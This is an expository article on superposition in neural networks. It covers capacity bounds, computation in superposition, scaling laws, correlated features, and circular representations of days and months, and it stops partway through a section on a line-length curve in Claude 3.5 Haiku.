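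For equiangular tight frames, Ivanitskiy's team found the exact worst-case limit on the number of active features. With overlaps of 0.03, the limit is 17. The readout is then at most 17 × 0.03 = 0.51 for an absent feature and at least 1 − 16 × 0.03 = 0.52 for a present one, so a threshold can separate them, but with 18 active features none can. The example layer has 20 active features, so it fails the worst-case test even with ideal directions.

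At this size, their theorem for random sets guarantees fewer active features than the worst-case limit. With the same overlaps and a 10% chance of any mistake, it covers an average of only five. The theorem is a sufficient condition with conservative constants, so the true figure may well be higher. Its guarantee grows faster with layer size, but it exceeds the worst-case limit only in larger layers. With m = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the random guarantee is 70 and the worst-case limit is 53. When m and n are both ten times larger, the figures are about 690 and 167. Rates such as "order m/log n" describe growth, and the constants can reverse the comparison for a layer of a given size.

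### Storing features and computing new ones

A network also has to compute with its features, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about dogs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that this can require far more neurons than storing features does. They consider networks that take sparse binary features and output the ANDs of n′ chosen pairs of them. If only a fixed number of the outputs are active at once, a layer can store them in a width of order log n′, but computing them requires a width of at least order √(n′ log n′).

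The argument works by counting possible tasks. Suppose the list has a million ANDs, which we may ask for in any order. There are 1,000,000! orders, and each needs a different network, so the weights must hold about 18.5 million bits to tell them apart. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square layer with about 1,500 neurons. In general, a fixed number of m × m layers has order m² weights, so m neurons can compute at most order m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit prove a similar bound for networks that get some inputs wrong.

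They also construct networks that come close to this limit, with a width of order √n′ · log n′. For inputs that appear in few outputs, the construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. A bias of −1 keeps those neurons off unless both inputs are active, and further steps remove the interference before the next layer. The basic version allows only two active inputs. For k active inputs, the width grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ log n, and k2ᵏ is 21 million at k = 20, so we can infer little from this construction about a layer like the one in the example.

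A theorem by Hänni and colleagues uses a width below the lower bound without contradicting it, because the two results concern different tasks. In the theorem, a single layer of width roughly √n computes *all* the pairwise ANDs of n features that are themselves in superposition. There are n′ ≈ n²/2 such pairs, so the width is roughly the fourth root of n′, well below √n′. Because the network computes every pair in a fixed arrangement, its weights don't have to specify which ANDs are needed or where each belongs. That information goes into the vectors that read the ANDs out, which don't count toward the width.

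The designed network resembles the random one that makes unused ANDs readable. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of its features are active. To read "French and dog", one averages the activations of the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, but each affects only a small share of them. As with the random network, the required width grows only as a power of log n if the inputs are not in superposition. However, the proof involves the eighth power of log₂ n, which Shi and colleagues point out is about 25 billion for a million features.

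When such layers are chained, small errors in one layer become larger in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert extra layers that push readings back towards 0 and 1. With these, a network of width m can emulate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about m^1.5 through many layers, for nearly all inputs. The extra layers wouldn't be necessary if features only had to be stored once and read once.

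### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early trained example, a network that computed the absolute values of sparse inputs with neurons shared between features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a seemingly cleaner case, a network with 50 ReLU neurons trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the rest. The paper already raised the suspicion that the trained network depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

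Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The original network first placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a bypass carried them around the neurons to the output. The directions overlapped slightly, so each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Training therefore rewarded the neurons for cancelling the leaks as well as for computing ReLUs. The actual target was

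y = ReLU(f) + Mf,

where the matrix M mixes the inputs together.

When Bhagat's team set the mixing term M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to that of the simple strategy. The network's advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, then shrank. These results are strong evidence that M produced the low loss, although the team could not fully explain how the trained network uses it. A solution they built by hand from M alone had the same general pattern as the trained network but a higher loss.

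The sequel, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), gives more support for computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing term and changed only the exponent that the loss applies to errors. With squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and computing only 50 gave a loss 28 times higher. Every exponent they tried above 2, the lowest being 2.5, had the same effect.

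One error of size 1 and a hundred errors of size 0.1 have the same total squared error. With fourth powers, the single large error adds a hundred times as much to the loss as the small ones combined, so training favors spreading the errors over all the functions. In the trained network, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the largest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. So 50 neurons can learn to approximate 100 functions of sparse inputs, but whether they do so in this setup depends on how heavily the loss penalizes large errors.

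### Superposition and scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls regularly as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that interference between features explains part of this pattern. They trained the 2022 toy model on data in which the i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. They could produce weak or strong superposition from the same data by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or stretches the feature directions.

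With weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. The loss is proportional to the sum of the dropped features' activation probabilities. For α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. Their squared overlaps are about 1/m, where m is the network's width, as the Welch bound suggests, so the loss also falls like 1/m. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions, but not for very steep ones. At most about m²/2 directions can be equally spaced at the Welch bound, and the rarer features beyond that number overlap more. If these rarer features dominate the loss, it should fall like 1/m^(2(α−1)). In the experiments, the exponent was roughly the larger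 of 1 and 2(α − 1), which are equal at α = 1.5. Liu and colleagues describe this rule as an observation that they can explain at the two extremes but cannot derive.

To compare the toy model with real language models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as one atomic feature. So n is the vocabulary size, and the feature directions are the rows of the matrix that turns the model's last activation vector into predictions. They examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m, and token frequencies had an α close to 1. Under these conditions, the toy model predicts an exponent of 1. After allowing for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they fitted an exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a family of models from an earlier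 study of scaling.

The agreement is good but doesn't establish the mechanism. Larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, and Liu's team acknowledge that processing in the layers must also contribute to the loss. To explain an exponent near 1 for the whole model, they have to assume that this second contribution shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an alternative toy model in which the loss falls as 1/m because the network averages many noisy components that do the same job, though they think this model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

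The results also depend on treating tokens as the features. A layer with 4,000 dimensions has room for about 8 million directions at the Welch bound, far more than the roughly 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary. If the features are concepts instead, there may be more than 8 million of them, and nobody has measured how their frequencies fall off. If α were 2 for concepts, the same rule would predict an exponent of 2, which would no longer match real models.

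## What happens when features are not independent

Most of the calculations so far assume that features occur independently, but real features don't. For example, a text that mentions a goalkeeper is far more likely than most to mention a penalty. Such dependence can change which code is best even when each feature occurs as often as before. Two binary features in one dimension are enough to show this.

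### Two features that meet more or less often

Let each feature be active with probability 0.1, and let c be the probability that both are active. Each is then active alone with probability 0.1 − c. If the features never meet, c is 0. If they always appear together, c is 0.1, and if they are independent, c is 0.01. There are three obvious codes:

- The opposed code is the earlier one, h = f_1 − f_2 with a ReLU decoder. It still fails only when both features are active, so its average error of 2p² becomes 2c.
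- The aligned code stores h = f_1 + f_2 and reads each feature as h/2. It is exact when both features are active or neither is. When one is active alone, both readings are 1/2 and the squared error is 1/2. This happens with probability 2(0.1 − c), so the average error is 0.1 − c.
- The third code keeps feature 1 and always reads feature 2 as zero. Its error is 0.1 for every c.

| c | How the features relate | Opposed | Aligned | One kept |
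|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never together | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | independent | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | usually together | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The activation probability is 0.1 in every row, yet the opposed code goes from perfect to worst as c increases. It does worse than the aligned code once c passes 1/30. For a general activation probability p, the crossover is at c = p/3, where each feature is present on a third of the inputs that contain the other. Making both features ten times rarer wouldn't make the opposed code better than the aligned code if this fraction stayed the same.

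The aligned code also needs no ReLU. When the features are independent, a linear decoder in this example can reach an R² of at most 1/2. With the aligned code, the maximum is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ = (c − 0.01)/0.09 is the correlation between the two features. At c = 0.08, ρ is 0.78 and the maximum R² is 0.89.

The table slightly understates how much a decoder could recover from the third code. At c = 0.08, a decoder could guess that feature 2 has the same value as feature 1 and would be wrong on only 4% of inputs. Feature 2 would then have an R² of 0.56, although its direction has length zero and changing its value has no effect on h. A linear probe for feature 2 would therefore look moderately successful on a layer that doesn't store it.

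### Correlated groups in the 2022 model

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero, though their values when active were drawn independently. These sets were meant to represent features like fur, ears and eyes, which tend to appear in the same pictures. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

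When the networks had two dimensions for four features in two correlated pairs, they placed the members of each pair at right angles. When the pairs were anticorrelated, they placed the members opposite each other. Features in opposite directions don't interfere if they are never active together. If they are always active together, they interfere every time they appear, so it is better for each to point away from a member of the other pair. Interference then occurs only when both pairs are active, which at p = 0.05 happens on one input in 400, rather than whenever at least one pair is active, which happens on about one in ten.

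In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were still nearly perpendicular, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that, if real networks do this too, researchers could ignore superposition when studying a slice of the data where only one such set is active. They could then safely use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

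Correlated features can't always be placed at right angles to each other. When three correlated pairs shared two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. The researchers say independent features would not produce this arrangement. If two correlated features must overlap, it is better for each to raise the other's reading than to lower it.

The hexagon persisted only while the features were rare, up to a p of about 0.05. As p rose, the pairs merged one at a time, and all three had merged by a p of about 0.25. For a merged pair with values a and b, the network stores the sum, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference, (a − b)/√2. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, losing the difference adds an average squared error of 1/12 each time the pair appears, compared with 1/3 for keeping a and reading b as zero.

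The researchers listed six features, but the network ended up with three, none of which was on the list. Each is the sum of two listed features, such as "cat plus car", which seemed an unnatural feature when cats and cars were unrelated. Neither a person nor a sparse autoencoder could discover from the activation vectors that each sum had once been two features.

Training passed through some of the same stages in a run with two correlated sets of three features and three dimensions. The network first learned something close to PCA, then ended with the feature directions at the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

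### Words that help to reconstruct each other

In the bag-of-words model of Prieto and colleagues, whose features are 10,000 frequent words from WikiText-103, related words often have similar directions even though the network isn't forced to merge them. This looks like the reverse of the 2022 result. Prieto's team attribute the difference to the earlier data, in which every principal component accounted for considerable variance, so projecting the features onto a few components made the members of a pair indistinguishable. In text, a modest number of components accounts for most of the variance, and thousands of words can share those components and still differ.

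Their argument starts with an autoencoder that has no ReLU, and measures each feature from its average. The reconstruction of feature i is

f̂_i = ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j.

The second term is the interference. The best such autoencoder makes WᵀW equal to P, the projection onto the m leading principal components of the feature covariance matrix. Suppose the data vary only within those m dimensions. Then P leaves every input unchanged, so f̂_i = f_i, and rearranging gives

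Σ_{j≠i} P_ij f_j = (1 − P_ii) f_i.

The interference is now proportional to the correct value. The direction w_i is too short to give the full reading by itself, and the other active features supply the rest. In the simplest case, two features always appear together. Every entry of P is then 1/2, so each feature gets half of its reading from itself and half from its partner. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

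Real text only approximately satisfies the condition. Some variance falls outside the leading components and produces false readings, but a ReLU and a negative bias can remove them. The two mechanisms can therefore work together in the same network.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours the constructive solution. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature it represents needs a direction of length about one, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features represented. For the projection, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for a filtering network that represents every word and 200 for the projection. In the two-feature example, the opposed code has a total squared length of 2, while the aligned code needs only 1 if the same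 directions write and read the features.

Narrow layers also favour arrangements that reflect which features occur together. Prieto's team made synthetic data with twelve features in a ring, where neighbours tended to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network matched the linear one and kept the ring. On the same data, it switched to antipodal pairs with six to ten dimensions and gave each feature its own dimension with twelve. In the word model, a layer with 200 dimensions produced clear clusters of verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. A small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far also produced clusters, though its task is close to the word model's.

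The most direct example of the mechanism is the word "Beatles". When it is the only active feature, the network barely reconstructs it. On chunks of real text held out from training, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the held-out chunks that contain "Beatles", the reconstruction is better than it is for the word alone. Related words raise the reconstructed value, and the negative bias stops them from producing a false "Beatles" when the word is absent. Similarly, "Christmas" has a reconstructed value of 0.2 out of 1 when it appears alone, and words such as "December" raise it.

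The drawback is that the network misses words that appear in unusual contexts. It can reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, among other weather terms but not elsewhere. The direction labelled "mbar" might therefore represent the weather report around the word rather than the word itself. The researchers treat it as the word by definition, because "mbar" is on their list. With only the activation vectors to go on, "weather report" might be the better label.

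Longer chunks of text made the effect stronger. They contain more words, so the features are less sparse, which would increase interference if the words were independent. But longer chunks also have stronger shared structure. Fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear map could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output.

Prieto's team also sorted the words in a model with m = 800, requiring an R² of at least 0.5. They found 522 words in linear superposition, meaning a linear decoder met this threshold, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 words, more than half the list, were in neither group. Any successful decoder satisfies the definition, so a better decoder might recover some of these words.

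The linear test measures which decoder is sufficient, which isn't quite the same as where the reading comes from, so 522 is not a count of the words that benefit from constructive interference. Those 522 are the most frequent words in the vocabulary, and 800 dimensions are enough to give each of them a nearly separate direction. A word like that passes the test as long as it overlaps slightly with one other word. Conversely, a word can get a lot of help from its context and still need the ReLU to prevent false positives, as "Beatles" seems to.

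Clusters of feature directions are also weak evidence that a network can tell the features apart. Words with an R² below 0.3 clustered with related words, even though the network stored little about each one individually. Medicine, astronomy and chemistry formed separate groups inside a larger region for science.

### Whether different training runs agree

Dependence between features also affects how repeatable the geometry is across networks. Elhage and colleagues wondered whether polysemantic neurons group the same features in every network. If the groupings were random, one could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. Their experiments with correlated features made them doubt that the groupings are random.

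Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured the effect. Their toy network receives sparse evidence for each of several classes, squeezes it through a narrow layer, and has to name the class with the most evidence. They trained ten networks from different random starts under each of three conditions:

- no correlation between inputs;
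- paired correlation, where evidence for one class always comes with evidence for a partner class;
- global correlation, where the classes form a ring and neighbours tend to be active together.

With 30 classes there are 435 pairs of class directions, and each pair has a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To compare two networks, the researchers correlated their lists of 435 cosines. Rotating a whole network doesn't affect the result, because it leaves every cosine unchanged. They then averaged over all 45 pairs of networks:

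| Classes | Dimensions | No correlation | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Paired correlation has a modest effect with 30 classes. It pushes partners toward being perpendicular, but this applies to only 15 of the 435 pairwise cosines. With six classes it applies to three of the 15, and the similarity between networks rises much more. Global correlation affects every pair, and the networks end up nearly alike.

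This makes finding the same directions in every training run weaker evidence for a feature set. In these experiments, agreement between runs mostly reflects correlations in the data. Networks trained without correlation arranged their features differently each time, even though the researchers had specified those features just as definitely.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These classifiers arranged the class directions consistently, with cat close to dog, for example. Each photograph has only one label, so the labels can't explain why cat and dog are close. The researchers think the arrangement depends on which classes are hard for the network to distinguish. When they started instead from a network pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%,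 and the ten directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly from run to run. The photographs were the same in both cases, so the earlier geometry depended on what the network had learned to distinguish as well as on the data.

### Incidental and structural interference

Features might share dimensions to save space, or because a relation between them is useful to the network. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case incidental interference and the second structural interference. For example, marine biology and abstract algebra seldom come up in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both, and someone interpreting the network would want to separate them. The days of the week, however, may share a subspace because their order matters, so separating them would lose information.

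Ivanov's team illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. A method that returns five separate directions does not identify the two groups they form. The team recover the groups from the m × m matrix WWᵀ, which stays the same however the features are numbered. This matrix stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector on the heads–tails axis by 2. These factors are its eigenvalues, and the directions that share an eigenvalue form an eigenspace. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the feature capacities, or shares of a dimension per feature, in a triangle and an antipodal pair respectively.

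If the feature capacities add up to exactly m, every feature provably lies in a single eigenspace. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, the sum came close to m. Grouping features by eigenspace can still be too coarse. If the example had a second, unrelated antipodal pair on a fourth axis, that pair would also have an eigenvalue of 2, so both pairs would fall into the same eigenspace.

The distinction is useful, but WWᵀ doesn't show which kind of interference produced a given shape. Three unrelated, equally rare features in two dimensions can form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors. The experiments used the standard toy model, whose features have no relations for the network to represent, so every shape they produced was incidental. The examples also don't separate the two kinds cleanly. A coin never lands heads and tails at once, so heads and tails also fit the description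 of incidental interference, which occurs between features that rarely or never appear together.

One possible test for incidental sharing is to widen the layer, which should make such sharing disappear. In the bag-of-words model, the directions for month words formed a circle in narrow layers but became nearly perpendicular as the layer widened. Roman numerals did the same at greater widths. The sharing was therefore incidental by this test, even though the arrangement reflected relations between the words. Saving space can explain why features share dimensions at all, but the correlations between features explain which ones end up next to each other.

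Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing how features are arranged with how often they are active together. If the two match, superposition is a good explanation. If the arrangement has structure but the features are uncorrelated, the task must have produced that structure. One example is their network that learned a map of US cities from pairs that each appeared only once.

### Whether the correlations already contain the answer

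Critics of this work fairly object that deriving a geometry from assumed correlations between features explains much less than it seems to. A theory of independent features predicts the geometry from a few numbers, such as n, m and p. If the theorist can also specify how every pair of features is correlated, those choices nearly determine the geometry.

In a linear autoencoder, the covariance matrix determines WᵀW, which determines all the feature directions up to a rotation. Specifying the directions this way takes more numbers than listing W itself. For 10,000 words there are about 50 million pairwise correlations, about six times the 8 million entries in W for a layer with 800 dimensions.

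Work on word embeddings strengthens the complaint because it derives the geometry without mentioning superposition. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result about embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For each pair, a table records roughly the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. The embeddings are the table's leading eigenvectors, suitably scaled. If the entry for two months or two years depends only on how far apart they are, the coordinates of the embeddings must be waves, and the researchers calculated the waves' sizes and frequencies. The predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

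Twelve months have 66 pairwise correlations, but if the correlation between two months depends only on the distance between them, a single curve can describe all 66. Karkada's team found that an exponential curve with one adjustable parameter fitted well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, a paper from October 2026, extends the argument from this symmetry to others, including those of a sphere, and uses it to explain how language models represent the positions of objects in the night sky.

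That paper proves that whenever a symmetry leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embeddings consist of the basic patterns of that symmetry. For a ring, these patterns are waves. In these cases, a short description of the data explains the embeddings, and the correlations follow from that description.

The correlations among the features of interest also don't always determine their geometry. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, embeddings of moderate dimension still arranged the months in order. The time of year affects many other words, and the months' relations to those words were enough to order them. So the geometry of twelve features can depend on thousands of others that a shorter list would leave out.

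Networks with a ReLU give a further reason not to accept the complaint in full. The twelve-feature ring produced three different geometries from the same correlations, depending on the width of the layer. Pairwise correlations don't even determine which code is best at a fixed width. Take three binary features in two dimensions, each active with probability 0.1, with every pair active together with probability 0.01. All the pairwise correlations are zero. Let t be the probability that all three are active, which can still be anything from 0 to 0.01. With three arrows 120° apart and a ReLU decoder, the total error is

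1.5(0.01 − t) + 3t = 0.015 + 1.5t.

If two features share a dimension as an antipodal pair and the third has its own dimension, the error is 0.02 for every t. The triangle has a lower error when t is below about 0.0033 and a higher error when t is above it, even though the pairwise correlations are the same for every t.

The complaint is therefore strongest where a linear decoder is enough and weaker where the ReLU matters. But correlations also depend on which features are listed, and no choice of decoder can remove that dependence. For example, the data from the start of this section, at c = 0.08, can also be described by the sum of the two features, s = f_1 + f_2, and their difference, d = f_1 − f_2. These are uncorrelated because f_1 and f_2 have equal variance. The aligned code stores s exactly and drops d, so with this list there is no interference, constructive or otherwise.

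The original list isn't sparser either. On average, 0.2 of the original features are active per input, compared with 0.16 for the sum s and difference d, because s is nonzero on 12% of inputs and d on 4%. If the features were independent (c = 0.01), the average for s and d would be 0.37, and the original list would be clearly sparser. Researchers can't measure the correlations between features in a trained network until they have decided what the features are.

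## Features with more than one dimension

Lists of features can also differ in whether each feature is a single direction. The days of the week could be listed as seven features, each with its own direction, or as one feature that takes seven values and occupies a plane. The second list reduces n by six. It also changes what counts as interference, because an overlap between Monday and Tuesday becomes part of the shape of one feature instead of interference between two.

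### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to have any number of dimensions. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function f that assigns d numbers to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on that set. Any two ordinary features could be relabelled as one two-dimensional feature in this way, so they add a test for whether the combination is genuine. A feature f is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

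Rf + c = (a, b),

whose joint distribution, over the inputs where f is active, meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is separable, meaning that a and b are independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- It is a mixture of two distributions that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions: p(a, b) = w p_1(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p_2(a, b), where w lies between 0 and 1 and δ(b) means that b is exactly zero.

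A feature f is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. For example, the latitude and longitude of places are separable. Breed of dog is a mixture, because each breed can have its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

A continuous circle is irreducible. If we know a point's horizontal position, at most two vertical positions are possible, so the coordinates are not independent, however we rotate the circle. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability. However, seven exact points on a circle are a mixture on a strict reading of the formula, because a line through any two of them holds two-sevenths of the distribution.

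Real activation vectors rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, a and b, over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line, where the band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. Seven exact points score 29% on the mixture index and a continuous circle scores about 22%, so the circle is slightly less like a mixture by this measure.

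They then restate the superposition hypothesis as

h = Σ V_i f_i,

where f_i is now an irreducible feature with d_i dimensions, V_i is a matrix with m rows and d_i columns, and the subspaces for different features are nearly perpendicular. This is stricter than the original hypothesis, because one can always write a multidimensional feature as a sum of one-dimensional ones. The space that the features need now depends on the total d_1 + … + d_n, and n alone no longer determines it.

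### Searching for circles

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an SAE to represent a plane with many latents pointing in similar directions within it, because the sparsity penalty discourages using a few latents that are usually active together. So they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors using one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components.

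"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports that GPT-2 represents the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle, and that Mistral does the same for the days and the months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

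The researchers found few such features. They divided the GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups and ranked them by combining the two measures of irreducibility. The days group ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the measures were combined differently, the months ranked 105th. The researchers also looked through plots of 500 GPT-2 groups and about 2,000 Mistral groups. Most showed no obvious structure, and in Mistral only the days and months stood out.

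They could not tell whether multidimensional features are uncommon, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them. People may also be better at spotting circles than other shapes. Earlier researchers had found that small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, place those numbers on circles, so circles were a familiar shape to look for.

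### Calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give. A clear shape in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

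For Mistral and Llama, the team located the circle with a linear probe, moved the activation from one day's position to another's, and set the activation's components outside the circle's plane to their averages. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with one from a question about the other day. When the team moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encoded the day.

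These experiments are good evidence that the plane matters, but weaker evidence that it holds a single feature, because moving around a circle changes both coordinates, and each could be a separate feature. The case for a single feature rests on the definition of irreducibility, which the researchers acknowledge is purely statistical and doesn't refer to interventions.

### Linear without being one-dimensional

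The work on circles prompted Chris Olah's 2024 revision, published by Anthropic, which separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add and scale. A curved feature can also add and scale, but scaling restricts its shape. If doubling the vector for Monday means "Monday, more strongly", then every point on the ray from zero through that vector means Monday, and only a change of angle can change which day it represents. The cone in GPT-2 and the importance of the angle in Mistral both fit this description.

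Olah points out that each ray has a fixed meaning, so it works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Probes and steering experiments usually concern one chosen property, so their results are evidence of linear behaviour whether or not features are one-dimensional. But no ray is special, and if each counted as a feature, a single circle would contain infinitely many features in two dimensions. One could also count two features, the sine and cosine of the angle, or seven, one for each day of the week.

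One proposed reason to count the days of the week as a single feature is continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days look more like positions on one scale than like separate items. Engels's team ran a similar test on Mistral and found that "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday. This result favours a single feature only moderately, because a model with seven separate features could produce much the same result by activating two neighbouring days at once.

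### Why the order matters

Some researchers argue that the superposition hypothesis doesn't account for the circle formed by the days of the week. Superposition can explain why the seven directions overlap, but they say it doesn't explain why the days are in order.

Suppose an account based on superposition theory correctly listed every feature in a layer and when each is active, but specified only that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Someone could build a new layer from this account by choosing nearly perpendicular directions at random. The new layer would have the same features, but its directions for the days of the week would probably not form an ordered circle, and later layers that relied on that order would fail. On this view, the positions of the directions carry information that the account omits.

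The seven days of the week can go around a regular heptagon in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. Every order has the same set of overlaps between days, so all 360 cause the same interference if the days are equally common and equally related. But only three of the orders allow a single linear map to add two days to any starting day. Calendar order is one of the three, and its map is a rotation.

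The argument counts against any version of the theory in which only total interference matters. It doesn't rule out a version that includes correlations between features, since neighbouring days or months may be related in ways distant ones are not.

### Twelve months or one calendar

Prieto and colleagues explain the circle of months as an arrangement of twelve one-dimensional features. In their bag-of-words autoencoder, the twelve month directions form a circle when plotted along their top two principal components, yet a linear decoder reconstructs the twelve features with an R² of 0.98. The circle arises because the network compresses correlated features together. January appears in passages with February and December more often than with August, so neighbouring months can reinforce each other through constructive interference.

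The high R² also suggests that the circle is only part of the arrangement. If the months were independent, two dimensions could give them an average R² of at most 2/12. Correlations raise that limit, but the decoder probably also uses dimensions that the plot leaves out.

Prieto and colleagues explain why other circles have a different origin by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature is a discrete property, such as a token being the word "cat", that a linear classifier can detect. A *value-coding* feature is a real number, such as an angle or a coordinate, that a linear map can estimate. If a network stores two coordinates, plotting them will produce a map even if nothing is in superposition.

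The network that learned a map of US cities has value-coding features, according to the researchers' test of whether an arrangement matches how often the features are active together. The network worked almost as well when they kept only its map coordinates. When they removed only the coordinates, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four quadrants. They repeated the experiment on a network trained on modular addition, which had learned sines and cosines of its inputs. This network was 100% accurate when intact, 94% with only those values, and 3% without them. In both networks, the values occupied less than a tenth of the dimensions.

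Days of the week and months are harder to classify because a circle of points can be both a set of separate features in superposition and a single multidimensional feature. If the seven days form a heptagon, a linear classifier can pick out each day, and a linear map can read off the coordinates. The order of the months matches their correlations in text, which suggests superposition, but Mistral and Llama also calculate with the angle. Correlations may have produced the circle, and the models may then have learned to use it as a value.

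The test can also mislead researchers who apply it only to the features in the circle. Karkada and colleagues edited their text so that no sentence mentioned two months. Someone who checked only the correlations between months in that text would find none and wrongly conclude that the task produced the circle. In a smaller reconstruction, a handful of seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

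Whether features are "active together" also depends on what counts as an input. Prieto's inputs are chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs, which can easily mention several months. The GPT-2 circles come from the activation vectors of single tokens, and a token normally names only one month. Months almost never occur together in a single token, so direct co-activation can't explain their order in the circles.

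### How to count one curve

A more recent example shows how far the counts can differ. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe predicts this number with an R² of 0.985, which makes it look like one feature stored along one direction.

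The researchers found that the model stores the count along a twisting curve. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation among the averages. Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million followed the count. Each responded to a different range, and about two were active at a time. The researchers also trained a classifier with a separate direction for each of the 150 counts.

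| Way of counting | Number |
|---|---|
| Curves | 1 |
| Dimensions that hold most of the curve | 6 |
| Latents that follow the count | 10 |
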